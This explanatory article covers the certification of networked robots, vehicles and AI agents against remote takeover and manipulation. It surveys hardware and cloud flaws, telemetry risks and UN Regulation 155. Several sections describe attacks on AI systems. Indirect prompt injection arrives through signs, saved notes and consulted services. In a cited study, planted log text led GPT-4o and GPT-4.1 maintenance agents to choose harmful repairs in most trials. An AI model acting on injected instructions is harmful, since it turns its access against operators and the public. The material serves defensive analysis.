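# Certifying AI systems against remote takeover and manipulation

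## What does it mean to take over or steer an AI system remotely?

Many products that use artificial intelligence (AI) stay connected to a network throughout their use. Delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) receive instructions and new software remotely and send data back. The connection lets a few people run a large fleet and lets manufacturers fix faults without recalling the machines, but it also gives other people a way to change what the machines do. *Remote compromise* means gaining control of all or part of a system over a network without permission. *Steering* is a broader term for remotely changing what an AI system does, with or without permission, through commands, updates, data or text that the system reads.

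Safety certification is one way for governments and buyers to check that such products are safe. An examiner assesses the product or its maker against a list of requirements and issues a document stating the result. When strangers can reach a product over a network and its maker can change it overnight, the document's value depends on whether the examiner considered remote interference and whether the product in use still matches the one examined.

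### A delivery robot and its four channels

For example, the operator of a robot that carries meals along the pavement might manage it through an account on a cloud service, which connects to the robot over a mobile link. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reads the robot's instructions and plans how to carry them out.

Remotely supervised delivery robots are already on the streets. The US company Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for that year. Remote supervisors watch them over video and help at road crossings or when a robot gets stuck. *Navigating the Last Mile*, an interview study of such operators, describes delivery robots in general as mostly autonomous, with human support from a distance. Some makers want to reduce that support. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is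 hitting the streets* that Coco Robotics' latest model runs without remote drivers.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) is the source of the language model in the example. It analyses a design for a ground robot with a cloud-hosted planner. Software on a nearby server combines the operator's task, a description of the scene, notes saved from earlier work and the safety rules into one prompt. The cloud model returns a plan, the server turns the plan into commands, and a wireless link carries them to the robot.

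Remote commands normally come from supervisors, dispatch software and, at the kerb, the customer whose app unlocks the cargo bin. An attacker can use a supervisor's login to do whatever the supervisor can, or get between the server and the robot, which requires no login. Nagaraja and colleagues describe altering commands in transit, or replaying an old, genuine command when it is no longer safe. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, includes a case in which the attacker replaces the model's decision with an order to carry on cleaning, just before it reaches the motors. The extent of the damage depends on where the attacker gets in. A hijacked radio link gives control of one robot, a supervisor's login gives control of the robots in that person's charge, and an administrator's account may give control of the fleet. Serve Robotics has designed its robots to override a supervisor's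 command and stop if the command would unintentionally risk a collision. This safeguard should also hinder a hijacker, though it would not stop one from sending a robot to the wrong address.

An *over-the-air update* is a change to a deployed system's software, model or settings that arrives over a network. Normally the maker sends it. Serve Robotics, for example, improves its AI models through frequent updates. This is probably the most valuable of the four to an attacker, because a hostile update can run with all the robot's own powers and survive a restart, and the same package usually goes to every unit. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, points out that trusting a cloud-controlled machine also means trusting cloud providers, software suppliers and the stores that hold its models. It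 lists unsafe model updates and compromised credentials among the failures that can change physical behaviour. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) likewise names credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets.

*Telemetry* is the operating data that a deployed system sends back to its maker or operator. Serve Robotics passes its robots' status to Uber Eats and DoorDash, and has begun to license video and laser-scanner data to AI companies for training. An eavesdropper on telemetry learns where a robot is and whom its cameras see. Falsified telemetry is worse, because people and software act on it. Nagaraja and colleagues give the example of a forged status message that reports that a robot has avoided an obstacle when it has not, so the server plans the robot's next move from false information. That forgery affects one robot, but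 if a maker trains new models on data its fleet records, as Serve does, false data from a few robots could in principle affect the next model, and so the whole fleet.

The content a robot reads can come from anybody, whether it is a customer's delivery note, a sign on a door or a web page. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on hijacked robot missions, adds transcribed speech, the robot's own memory and messages from other agents. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in such content so that an AI system acts for the attacker. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the attacker tampers with the task itself. In an indirect attack, the operator's task stays unchanged and the hostile text enters through the robot's observations, such as a printed notice or a label.

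An attacker may send a robot to a new destination, make it abandon a delivery, or just keep it from moving. *AuthGuard-R* mentions false but plausible warnings that keep a robot stopped. A doctored entry in a reference source can affect every robot whose model consults it, while a sign affects only the robots that pass it. The effect can also outlast the attack. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that if hostile text gets into the saved notes, it can come back each time the server builds a new prompt from them.

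### Breaking in, misleading and misusing access

Remote compromise happens when an outsider breaks into a system, for example by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. It is the usual concern of computer security. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) mentions a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which can be exploited without touching the machine.

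An outsider can also steer an AI system without breaking into it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) steered AI-guided drones and driving systems in simulation, and a real robotic vehicle, by putting signs in front of their cameras. The study's rules barred the attacker from touching the vehicle or tampering with its camera feed. Because the attacker never gained access to the system, an access log would have looked normal.

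People who are entitled to connect to a system can also misuse their access. A maker might use a repair channel to switch off a feature or pass on camera footage, or a supervisor might use the cameras to follow a neighbour. In these cases, the question is whether the owner agreed to that use. Serve Robotics runs its own fleet of sidewalk robots, so its licensing of video creates no dispute between maker and owner, though passers-by may have concerns. A restaurant chain that had bought the same robots might object. Outsourcing gives more people access. Outside vendors, some with service centres abroad, provide part of Serve's remote piloting, and the company lists insider theft and misuse among its risks.

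These situations call for different remedies. Encryption and strong passwords make a break-in harder, but they don't prevent a sign from misleading the system or a maker with a valid key from controlling it. A certificate limited to access control therefore addresses only break-ins.

An attack can also combine a break-in with manipulation. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker controls an outside information service that the cloud model consults. The service returns an entry stating that an updated site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in the area, and the model plans accordingly. The attacker may well have broken into the information service, but has only misled the robot. The operator's server has no record that the model consulted anything. Investigators would also struggle to work out what had happened, because no component in the design keeps tamper-evident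 logs. They could not tell with confidence whether a dangerous movement came from an operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor or the network.

### What AI adds to ordinary computer security

With ordinary software, an attacker who wants lasting control usually has to alter the program or its settings, and a defender can look for the change. A common method is to compute a digital fingerprint of each approved file and reject any file that does not match. A robot that goes to the wrong place because it read a hostile sign still passes this check, because all its files are the ones the maker approved.

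In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a field on a web page, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the typed text separately from the program's own command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models don't allow this separation, because a model takes in all its text as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), whether the text came from the operator or from a stranger.

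Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give priority to its operator's instructions, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning components that an outsider can manipulate into using their powers on the outsider's behalf, and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the risk. A certification examiner can check that a database program uses the fix for SQL injection, but there may be no equivalent fix to check for with prompt injection, which would leave the examiner to judge how much risk remains.

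People could fool machines long before language models existed. False satellite signals, for example, can mislead a navigation system without changing its code. Nagaraja and colleagues include such attacks, but argue that the consequences have grown. In an older vision system, a doctored image leads to a wrong label, such as a missed barrier. In their robot, the image is converted into a text description that becomes part of the prompt and can change the entire plan. However, Burbano and colleagues found that a plain sign often failed. In one case, a driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with instructions to proceed. Because they had to search for wording and appearance that worked, a robot that ignores one hostile sign may still follow another.

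An attacker can also take the slower route of tampering with a model's training data, which shapes the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Fingerprinting the file of weights shows whether anyone has changed it since approval, but not whether someone added misleading examples to the training data beforehand.

### What the different certificates attest

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows a product meets set requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, also applies the term to services, processes and organisations, and allows the requirements to be detailed or general. In everyday speech, people also use "certificate" for the results of at least four procedures, so two robots can both have certificates after very different examinations.

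In a self-declaration, the maker checks its own robot and signs a statement that the robot meets the requirements. Hiring a consultant does not make this an independent assessment if the consultant works under the maker's control. The buyer gets the maker's word, along with whatever evidence and legal liability support it.

In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for this case. A certificate means that such an assessor found the requirements fulfilled. Accreditation is the separate procedure for attesting that assessors are competent and impartial.

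*Type approval* is a public authority's decision that a product design may be sold, and it covers every unit built to that design. Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), for example, an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle satisfies the relevant requirements. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle, which states that it matches the approved type and complied with the rules in force when it was produced. Because the certificate refers to the time of production, it does not by itself cover software installed a year later. The definition on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's online collection of its laws, also covers systems and components, so an authority can approve a part on its own. According to the German car industry association VDA, the older EU procedure consisted mainly of testing prototypes before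 approval, and the regulation added regular spot checks on vehicles already approved.

A *management-system audit* examines an organisation's processes. For the delivery robot, an auditor might ask who has to approve an update before release, and whether staff follow that rule. A good result indicates that the company works in an orderly way, but it is only indirect evidence about the robot, because a well-run company can still ship a robot that a sign will mislead.

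Each of these documents has a scope, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. The issuing body may repeat its checks to keep the statement valid, a process called surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the statement when the product no longer meets the requirements.

### The attacker behind the certificate

A *threat model* is a statement of which attackers a system is meant to withstand and what access and resources they have. Every certificate depends on one, even if nobody has written it down. For example, a laboratory that measures the robot's braking distance in a quiet yard has assumed that nobody is interfering with the commands.

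Researchers tend to state what they assume about the attacker, and their assumptions differ. Burbano and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot see inside the model but can query it beforehand, and who knows the robot's task and standing instructions. *AuthGuard-R* argues for a harsher assumption, that the planner and all the untrusted material it reads may be fully hostile. Nagaraja and colleagues consider attackers ranging from eavesdroppers near the wireless link to people with prolonged physical access to the robot, and they treat the cloud model's output as untrusted. They exclude attackers who already have privileged access, tampering with the model before it reaches the operator, and attackers with nation-state capabilities.

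Those limits are reasonable for a study but less suitable for a certificate, since Serve Robotics tells its investors that state-sponsored attackers may target it. Suppose a laboratory tested the delivery robot against everything on Nagaraja and colleagues' list and the robot passed. The certificate could be accurate, but a city deciding whether to allow the robots would still not know how they would fare against a foreign agency that had corrupted the model, or an employee who already had the administrator's password.

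## How have connected machines been taken over or misled?

Security researchers carried out most of the well-documented takeovers of cars and robots. They usually buy a machine, find a way into it and tell the maker before they publish. The public record therefore contains much more about what attackers could do than about how often they try.

In 2015, researchers broke into a Jeep Cherokee through its media system and took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to fix the flaw. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) retells the case as an example of poor separation between a car's systems. A media system has good reasons to be online, but someone who breaks into it should not be able to reach the brakes.

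### Attacks from nearby

The Chinese company Unitree makes the G1 humanoid and the Go2 robot dog. Owners connect a new robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the robots would run commands hidden in those details, which gave anyone in Bluetooth range root access (full administrative control). *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, published by the engineers' society IEEE RAS, quotes their warning that the attack could spread by itself, because an infected robot can look for others nearby and take them over.

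The flaw affected four models, which run firmware (built-in software) from a common source, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, add that every unit protected its Bluetooth traffic with the same built-in key, so a key copied from one robot worked on the others. Type approval can cover a whole production run because the units are alike, but that similarity also helps attackers.

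The following month, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, bought a Go2 and found another way to break in two days after it arrived. Laflamme (2026) explains in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that a device on the same network could send the robot a program without logging in, and the robot would run it as root. Newer firmware had closed that route, but they reached the same faulty code through the robot's phone app by altering its stored list of ready-made movements. In both cases, pressing a button on the handheld controller ran the planted program, so the compromise lasted.

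Unitree reproduced both attacks in November 2025 and opened a formal channel for security reports that month. It released a patch for the app attack in February 2026, about four months after Laflamme first contacted the company. He did not retest it. He expects the network flaw to remain in the education and research edition (EDU) because of what that product has to do.

In August 2026 Laflamme published an attack on the G1 that again used the Bluetooth setup feature to get in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) records that the attack worked on the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2, without pairing or a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a separate attack from the local network that combined three weaknesses, including an encryption key that any program on the robot could read. Laflamme said the Bluetooth attack could spread from robot to robot, but Modern Robotics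 & A.I. points out that he had tried this only on two robots in one room.

On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware release fixed the problem. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, was said to block the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this. The two Bluetooth flaws were disclosed eleven months apart. An examiner who checked only that the 2025 flaw had been fixed would have passed a robot that strangers could still take over through the same feature.

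Unitree is not unusually careless. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, although the comparison behind that judgement credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets, which their own findings contradict. INCIBE also warns in *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) that outsiders might be able to alter Unitree's updates, though nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered package into the update process.

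Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory dated 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Someone with a modified app could join the operator's active session unnoticed. An intruder on the network could also impersonate the operator, disconnect the real one and stop them from regaining control, because the robot did not cryptographically verify who was sending its commands.

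The advisory does not state how many robots the researchers tested, and it lists no fix. A laboratory might well have certified that the emergency stop works, but the robot's safety also depends on who can trigger the stop and whether the operator still can.

Some of the same researchers had examined the Vision 60 before. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published in October, covers three earlier flaws in the robot's firmware, one of them critical. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) rates the critical flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi among the ways to connect to the robot remotely. A mobile connection could let someone attack the robot from far away.

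### Permissions in the cloud

A Bluetooth attacker has to be within radio range, but a flaw in a maker's cloud service removes that limit. At a December 2025 event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also got root access by prompt injection through the robot's AI agent. Laflamme, who also worked on the G1, found that Unitree's cloud service would give any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the missing check in July 2026, before he published.

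Shark robot vacuums had a similar problem on a much larger scale. A researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and copied its digital certificate, a file that identifies the vacuum to Amazon's cloud. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that each vacuum should have a private inbox there. But the maker, SharkNinja, had set the permissions so loosely that anyone with one vacuum's certificate could read and write to the inboxes of all the Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud, which has 39 regions.

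According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, an attacker could use one stolen certificate to run commands as root on other people's vacuums. Tokay0 tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought and gained remote control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

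Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State called the vulnerability in a Shark robot vacuum a classic case of authentication without proper authorisation (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). The cloud service correctly identified each vacuum but allowed it to do things that no vacuum needs to do.

Tokay0 also monitored the traffic in a single region for a day. Over 1.5 million vacuums showed up by serial number, and roughly 674,000 of them gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not take over those machines, and there is no public evidence that criminals did.

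tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March 2026. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* reports that he applied for a CVE number once the customary 90 days had passed. He published his method while the flaw was still open. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, and owners did not have to install anything. Four days later, the company told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

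A certification laboratory that examined only the vacuum could have missed the fault, because the wrong setting was in SharkNinja's cloud account. That let SharkNinja correct it quickly for every customer at once, but a later mistake in the same account could undo the correction without any change to the vacuum.

### What outgoing telemetry reveals

A connected machine can expose its owner even if nobody takes it over. In December 2024 it emerged that, for months, anyone online could have read data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas. The data included precise locations and owners' home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, so anyone who read it could work out where a particular person had driven and when. The flaw was in the cloud service the cars uploaded their data to, so a test of the cars alone would not have found it. gHale writes that ethical hackers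 found the flaw after a tip from a whistleblower, and that the leak was closed before attackers used it.

On 9 September 2025, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics spent ten minutes recording the data that a Unitree G1 robot was about to encrypt and send to its maker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the robot sent messages of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. These contained its battery state, posture, joint force and temperature, processor load and a list of which services were switched on. The robot did not notify its operator. The maker can learn from this data how a customer uses the machine, and the data would also help anyone planning an attack.

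The researchers call the robot a Trojan horse for surveillance. They found internal channels for sound, video and laser scans, and software for streaming video to a cloud service. They concede that their limited inspection could not confirm that sound or pictures left the robot.

The byte counts in the full report are another reason for caution. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives 187,378 bytes sent to the main server during the ten minutes, or about 2.5 kilobits a second, which is far too little for live video. The report also quotes a rate of 1.03 megabits a second, roughly 400 times as much, which cannot be the average for the same period. Alias Robotics develops the AI security software that both papers recommend as a defence, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm.

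The evidence that owners cannot easily control the telemetry is firmer. If someone stops the telemetry program, a supervising program restarts it, and the server addresses are in encrypted settings that an owner cannot readily change. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to block the connections at their own network, or to disconnect the robot completely at sensitive sites, which would disable many of its functions. Blocking only the internet connection would still leave the robot sending unencrypted sound, video and laser data over its local network, where another device can intercept it. The researchers told Unitree before they published, but their shorter paper mentions no change to the telemetry.

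### False data and the AI that acts on it

Telemetry can also carry an attack to whoever reads it. The forged obstacle report that Nagaraja and colleagues describe comes from an analysis of a design. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with false telemetry, though on websites rather than robots.

Companies have begun to use AI agents to maintain their computer systems. When errors pile up, the agent reads the system's logs and measurements, looks for the cause, and proposes a repair or carries it out. The attacker in this study has no login and knows nothing about the agent. He sends the public website requests that are bound to fail, and includes in them a sentence that gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and suggests a harmful "repair". The website logs the failed requests, including that sentence. Enough failed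 requests also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

Pasquini and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents looked after a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service, all built for testing. The attacker tried to make them install software from a hostile source, return to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials, which covered each of the 36 combinations of agent, model, service and attack goal five times. Another AI model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the harmful repair, even if nobody went on to break in.

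The researchers also put ten standard prompt injections into the same kind of log entry, in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of those runs. The false diagnosis was more persuasive because the agent's task was to find a diagnosis. Agents even added accurate details to it, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make the bad advice more convincing to a human supervisor.

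The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Both models are well behind those on sale in late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. The rate also depended on the kind of data. It fell to 82% on the hotel site, where the attacker could get text only into recorded web addresses and the encoding garbled it.

Encrypting or signing the logs would not have stopped the attack, because they were genuine records of what a visitor had sent. The researchers' defence starts before the agent goes into service, when a program sends a marker word through all the website's inputs and notes where it turns up in the telemetry. From then on, a filter replaces whatever appears in those places with a neutral label before the agent reads it.

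None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with this filter. The filter would not catch text that arrived through an input the setup had missed, or through a compromised tool. It also depends on the agent seldom needing a visitor's own words to find a fault in this job. A delivery robot has to read door signs and customers' notes, so it cannot discard them as easily.

No one has yet tested whether false reports from robots would mislead their makers in the same way. Alias Robotics found the G1's private key in a file that any program on the robot could read. Anyone who copied the key might be able to send reports in the robot's name. Unitree's server rejected an anonymous connection. The team prepared a login with the robot's credentials but held it back for ethical reasons.

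### What the counts of flaws measure

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the first analysis of the database, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

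Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% mostly describes other products. An attacker could use 167 of these 255 flaws (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. The true number of fixes may be higher, because a maker can repair a flaw without publishing the fact, and a repair made in the cloud leaves no new firmware version for outsiders to find. The group also judged that 81 of the flaws could have serious physical effects, but this is its own assessment and not a count of injuries or proven attacks.

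In the main study of cars, researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology compared 413 flaws in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade. They also traced each flaw to the design, the programming or the software on the car's chips. University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a shift in flaws from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, told gHale that the share found in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. Some of the flaws were very basic, such as passwords unchanged since installation.

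The share may have tripled because cloud services became less secure, because there are more of them, or because more people started to test them. Basu's other studies show how much the choice of sample matters. Basu (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024, or nearly 250 a year, against fewer than 140 a year in the newer sample. Basu, in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, used 180 publicly reported flaws in the software on cars' chips. Counts of robot flaws are also inconsistent. According to Mayoral-Vilches, researchers had classified more than 1,000 by 2020, about four times the number of robot-specific records in the 2026 database.

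All these samples start from flaws that somebody looked for, found and reported. A popular robot that costs a few thousand dollars will attract more researchers than an expensive one that only armies can buy, and a long list of flaws may partly reflect a maker that welcomes reports. The security firm IOActive (2026) argues that AI now lets people find flaws in robots without the specialist knowledge they once needed. If so, the number of reports could rise quickly without robots becoming less secure.

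The 65.5% in the robot database is not the chance that a robot will be attacked. Each record counts once, whether the flaw affects two machines or several hundred thousand, and whether or not anyone exploits it. An attacker who uses a stolen password or a misleading sign may not need a recorded flaw at all.

Counts of incidents come closer to that, but they have limits too. VicOne's *2026 Automotive Cybersecurity Report* (2026) lists 610 cases in the car industry in 2025, of which 161 had global effects. VicOne, which also helped build the robot database, sells security products. Its cases include attacks on companies' office systems, so the total is not a count of hijacked cars.

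### Device, cloud service or data

In most of the robot cases, the weak point was the device itself. Unitree's and Ghost Robotics' machines accepted commands from untrusted people, and proper login checks would have prevented several of the attacks. These are old faults with known fixes, and a certifier can test for them on a single robot. But the fixes spread slowly because new firmware has to reach each machine, and some editions may never get it.

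The cloud service is probably the more serious weakness for a large fleet. Tokay0 had to open only one vacuum to find a way into the others, and the Volkswagen leak exposed hundreds of thousands of drivers without anyone touching their cars. The Gothenburg figures also suggest this, though they have the same limits as any count of reported flaws. A certificate that covers only the machine leaves out the cloud service, where one mistake does the most damage.

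Misleading data is the hardest of these weaknesses to count or repair. A false log entry doesn't fit easily into a catalogue of software flaws, and there may be no faulty code to correct. The website agents were vulnerable because they read text that strangers could write and could act on it. To judge that risk, an examiner would need to know everything the AI reads, who can write to those sources, and what the AI is allowed to do in response.

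## How does vehicle type approval deal with cyberattack?

The Volkswagen leak and the Shark vacuum flaw both arose in a maker's cloud service rather than in the machine. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the main international rule on the cybersecurity of road vehicles, takes such services into account. It applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking. Pavement robots generally fall outside these categories, so their makers do not need approval under it.

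The regulation was made under a 1958 UN agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply such regulations as binding rules and recognise one another's approvals. To sell a car there, a maker needs type approval for the vehicle design, which it normally cannot get without a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. It gets the certificate through an audit of that system.

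### The audit of the maker

An approval authority, or a testing body working for it, carries out the audit. The maker describes its processes, signs a declaration that it will maintain them and must then demonstrate them. The auditors check how the company identifies and rates risks, tests its vehicles, keeps its risk assessments current and responds to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and use, until the last vehicle of the type is out of use. The maker must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers, which would include a cloud company.

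Car makers must keep monitoring their vehicles on the road, and must be able to find signs of an attack in vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. The regulation therefore encourages them to collect some of the kinds of telemetry that worried the researchers who examined Unitree's G1 robot.

The regulation requires the maker's processes to ensure that threats needing a response get one "within a reasonable timeframe", but it does not set a number of days. SharkNinja took 141 days to fix its cloud service after tokay0 reported the flaw. If a car maker took as long, one authority might accept the delay and another might not.

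The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority that issued it may check the maker at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, the authority may also withdraw the approvals of the maker's vehicles.

### From the threat list to a refusal

For each vehicle type, the maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The maker must identify the critical parts and consider how they affect one another and how the vehicle interacts with outside systems. The assessment must cover the threats listed in Annex 5 of the regulation and any other relevant risk.

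The list has 30 numbered entries in seven groups, which cover back-end servers (the computers that vehicles connect to), communication channels, update procedures, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and design weaknesses such as outdated encryption or leftover developer passwords. Most of the attacks on cars and robots described earlier would fit an entry on the list. For example, the route from the Jeep's media system to its brakes fits the entry on bypassing the separation between networks.

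Attacks on the AI itself fit the annex's list less well. The list includes spoofed messages, information from untrusted sources and interference with sensors, even with a magnet, but not a sign that misleads a driving model or tampering with training data. For untrusted information, the annex's remedy is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, which a vehicle cannot do with a printed sign because it has no digital signature. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which might expose some false signs. A careful manufacturer would include such attacks among the "other" risks, but the annex offers little guidance on them.

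Annex 5 also lists mitigations. The maker must implement those relevant to its risks, or find another suitable measure where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. Most of the listed mitigations are very general. For USB ports and similar connections, the annex requires "security controls" without specifying any. For malicious messages inside the vehicle, the maker need only consider ways of detecting them.

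The maker has to test its security measures before it applies for approval. The authority then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, either alone or with the maker. It tests a sample of the measures and focuses on risks rated high in the maker's own risk assessment, so it might miss a serious risk that the maker rated too low. The test is meant to check whether the maker has implemented the measures it documented, and a vehicle could pass even if a skilled attacker could get around them.

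The authority must refuse approval if the maker ignored a threat in the annex, left an identified risk without proportionate protection or did too little testing. It must also refuse if the maker left any space for third-party software on the vehicle unsecured, or supplied too little information for a proper assessment. A tester's successful break-in is not itself a ground for refusal, although it would be strong evidence that the protection was inadequate.

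### What an authority would see of a compromised server

Annex 5 lists three ways an attacker could get into the server that a maker uses to send commands to its cars: an employee abuses their privileges, someone gets in over the internet, perhaps through an unpatched flaw, or someone gains physical access and plugs in a USB stick. For the internet route, the mitigation is to apply security controls that minimise unauthorised access. The annex refers the maker to examples from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

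The maker's application has to describe the vehicle's external interfaces, the results of the risk assessment, and the mitigations and how they address the risks. It also has to describe the security tests and their results, and how the maker considered its supply chain. The authority would expect each of these to cover the server. The maker can keep more detailed material, perhaps the server's access settings or a full test report, but has to open it for inspection at the time of approval. The audit of the management system should have shown who watches the server for intruders and what they do when they find one.

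The authority does its practical testing on a vehicle. It could send the car a forged command and check that the car rejects it. But an intruder who controls the real server can send commands that the car correctly recognises as genuine. The regulation doesn't require the authority to try to break into the server, so the authority relies largely on the maker's own documents and tests for this threat.

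A car maker whose system had the same fault as SharkNinja's could truthfully write that every vehicle had its own digital certificate and that the server checked it. To discover that one car's certificate also gave access to the others, someone would have to log in as one car and try to command another. A good examiner would ask for the result of that test, but the regulation does not specifically require it.

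### How authorities check one another

Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient authority can let a car into markets where a stricter one would have refused it. Regulation 155 is meant to prevent this by making authorities share their methods. At least 14 days before granting its first approval, an authority must tell the others how it assesses makers and vehicles, including the minimum performance it expects for each requirement. It does this by uploading the information in English to DETA, a secure database, and must do so again whenever it changes its methods or criteria.

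The other authorities have 14 days from the notice to comment. If the first authority cannot take a comment into account, the two sides seek clarification under the 1958 agreement. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles then agrees on a common interpretation, which all the authorities must follow. After granting an approval, an authority has 14 days to upload it with the supporting documents, and other countries may study it and object.

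Authorities therefore give advance notice of their methods, but not of each new car. An authority that gives the minimum notice could grant the approval on the last day for comments. It is unclear from the regulation whether the authority has to wait for a dispute to end.

Governments argued about this exchange from the beginning. In 2020 the working party could not agree on the relevant paragraphs and sent the rest of the draft forward without them, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules. Later that year, Russia proposed that an authority should postpone an approval until the countries had agreed on an interpretation, but withdrew the proposal after Germany, Japan, France, Italy and the UK objected (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2020)). Germany, for instance, did not want requirements that differed from those in the 1958 agreement.

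DETA contains about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs. These cover all kinds of vehicle rules, not only cybersecurity. With so many, authorities probably examine only a few of each other's approvals closely.

### Should one authority issue both documents?

The management certificate and the vehicle approval can come from different countries. Participants at a January 2023 workshop on applying Regulation 155 discussed whether an authority could recognise a certificate issued in another country, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets these rules, then adopted guidance confirming that it could (GlobalAutoRegs). Experts later asked whether this recognition should be mutual, and several delegations opposed the idea.

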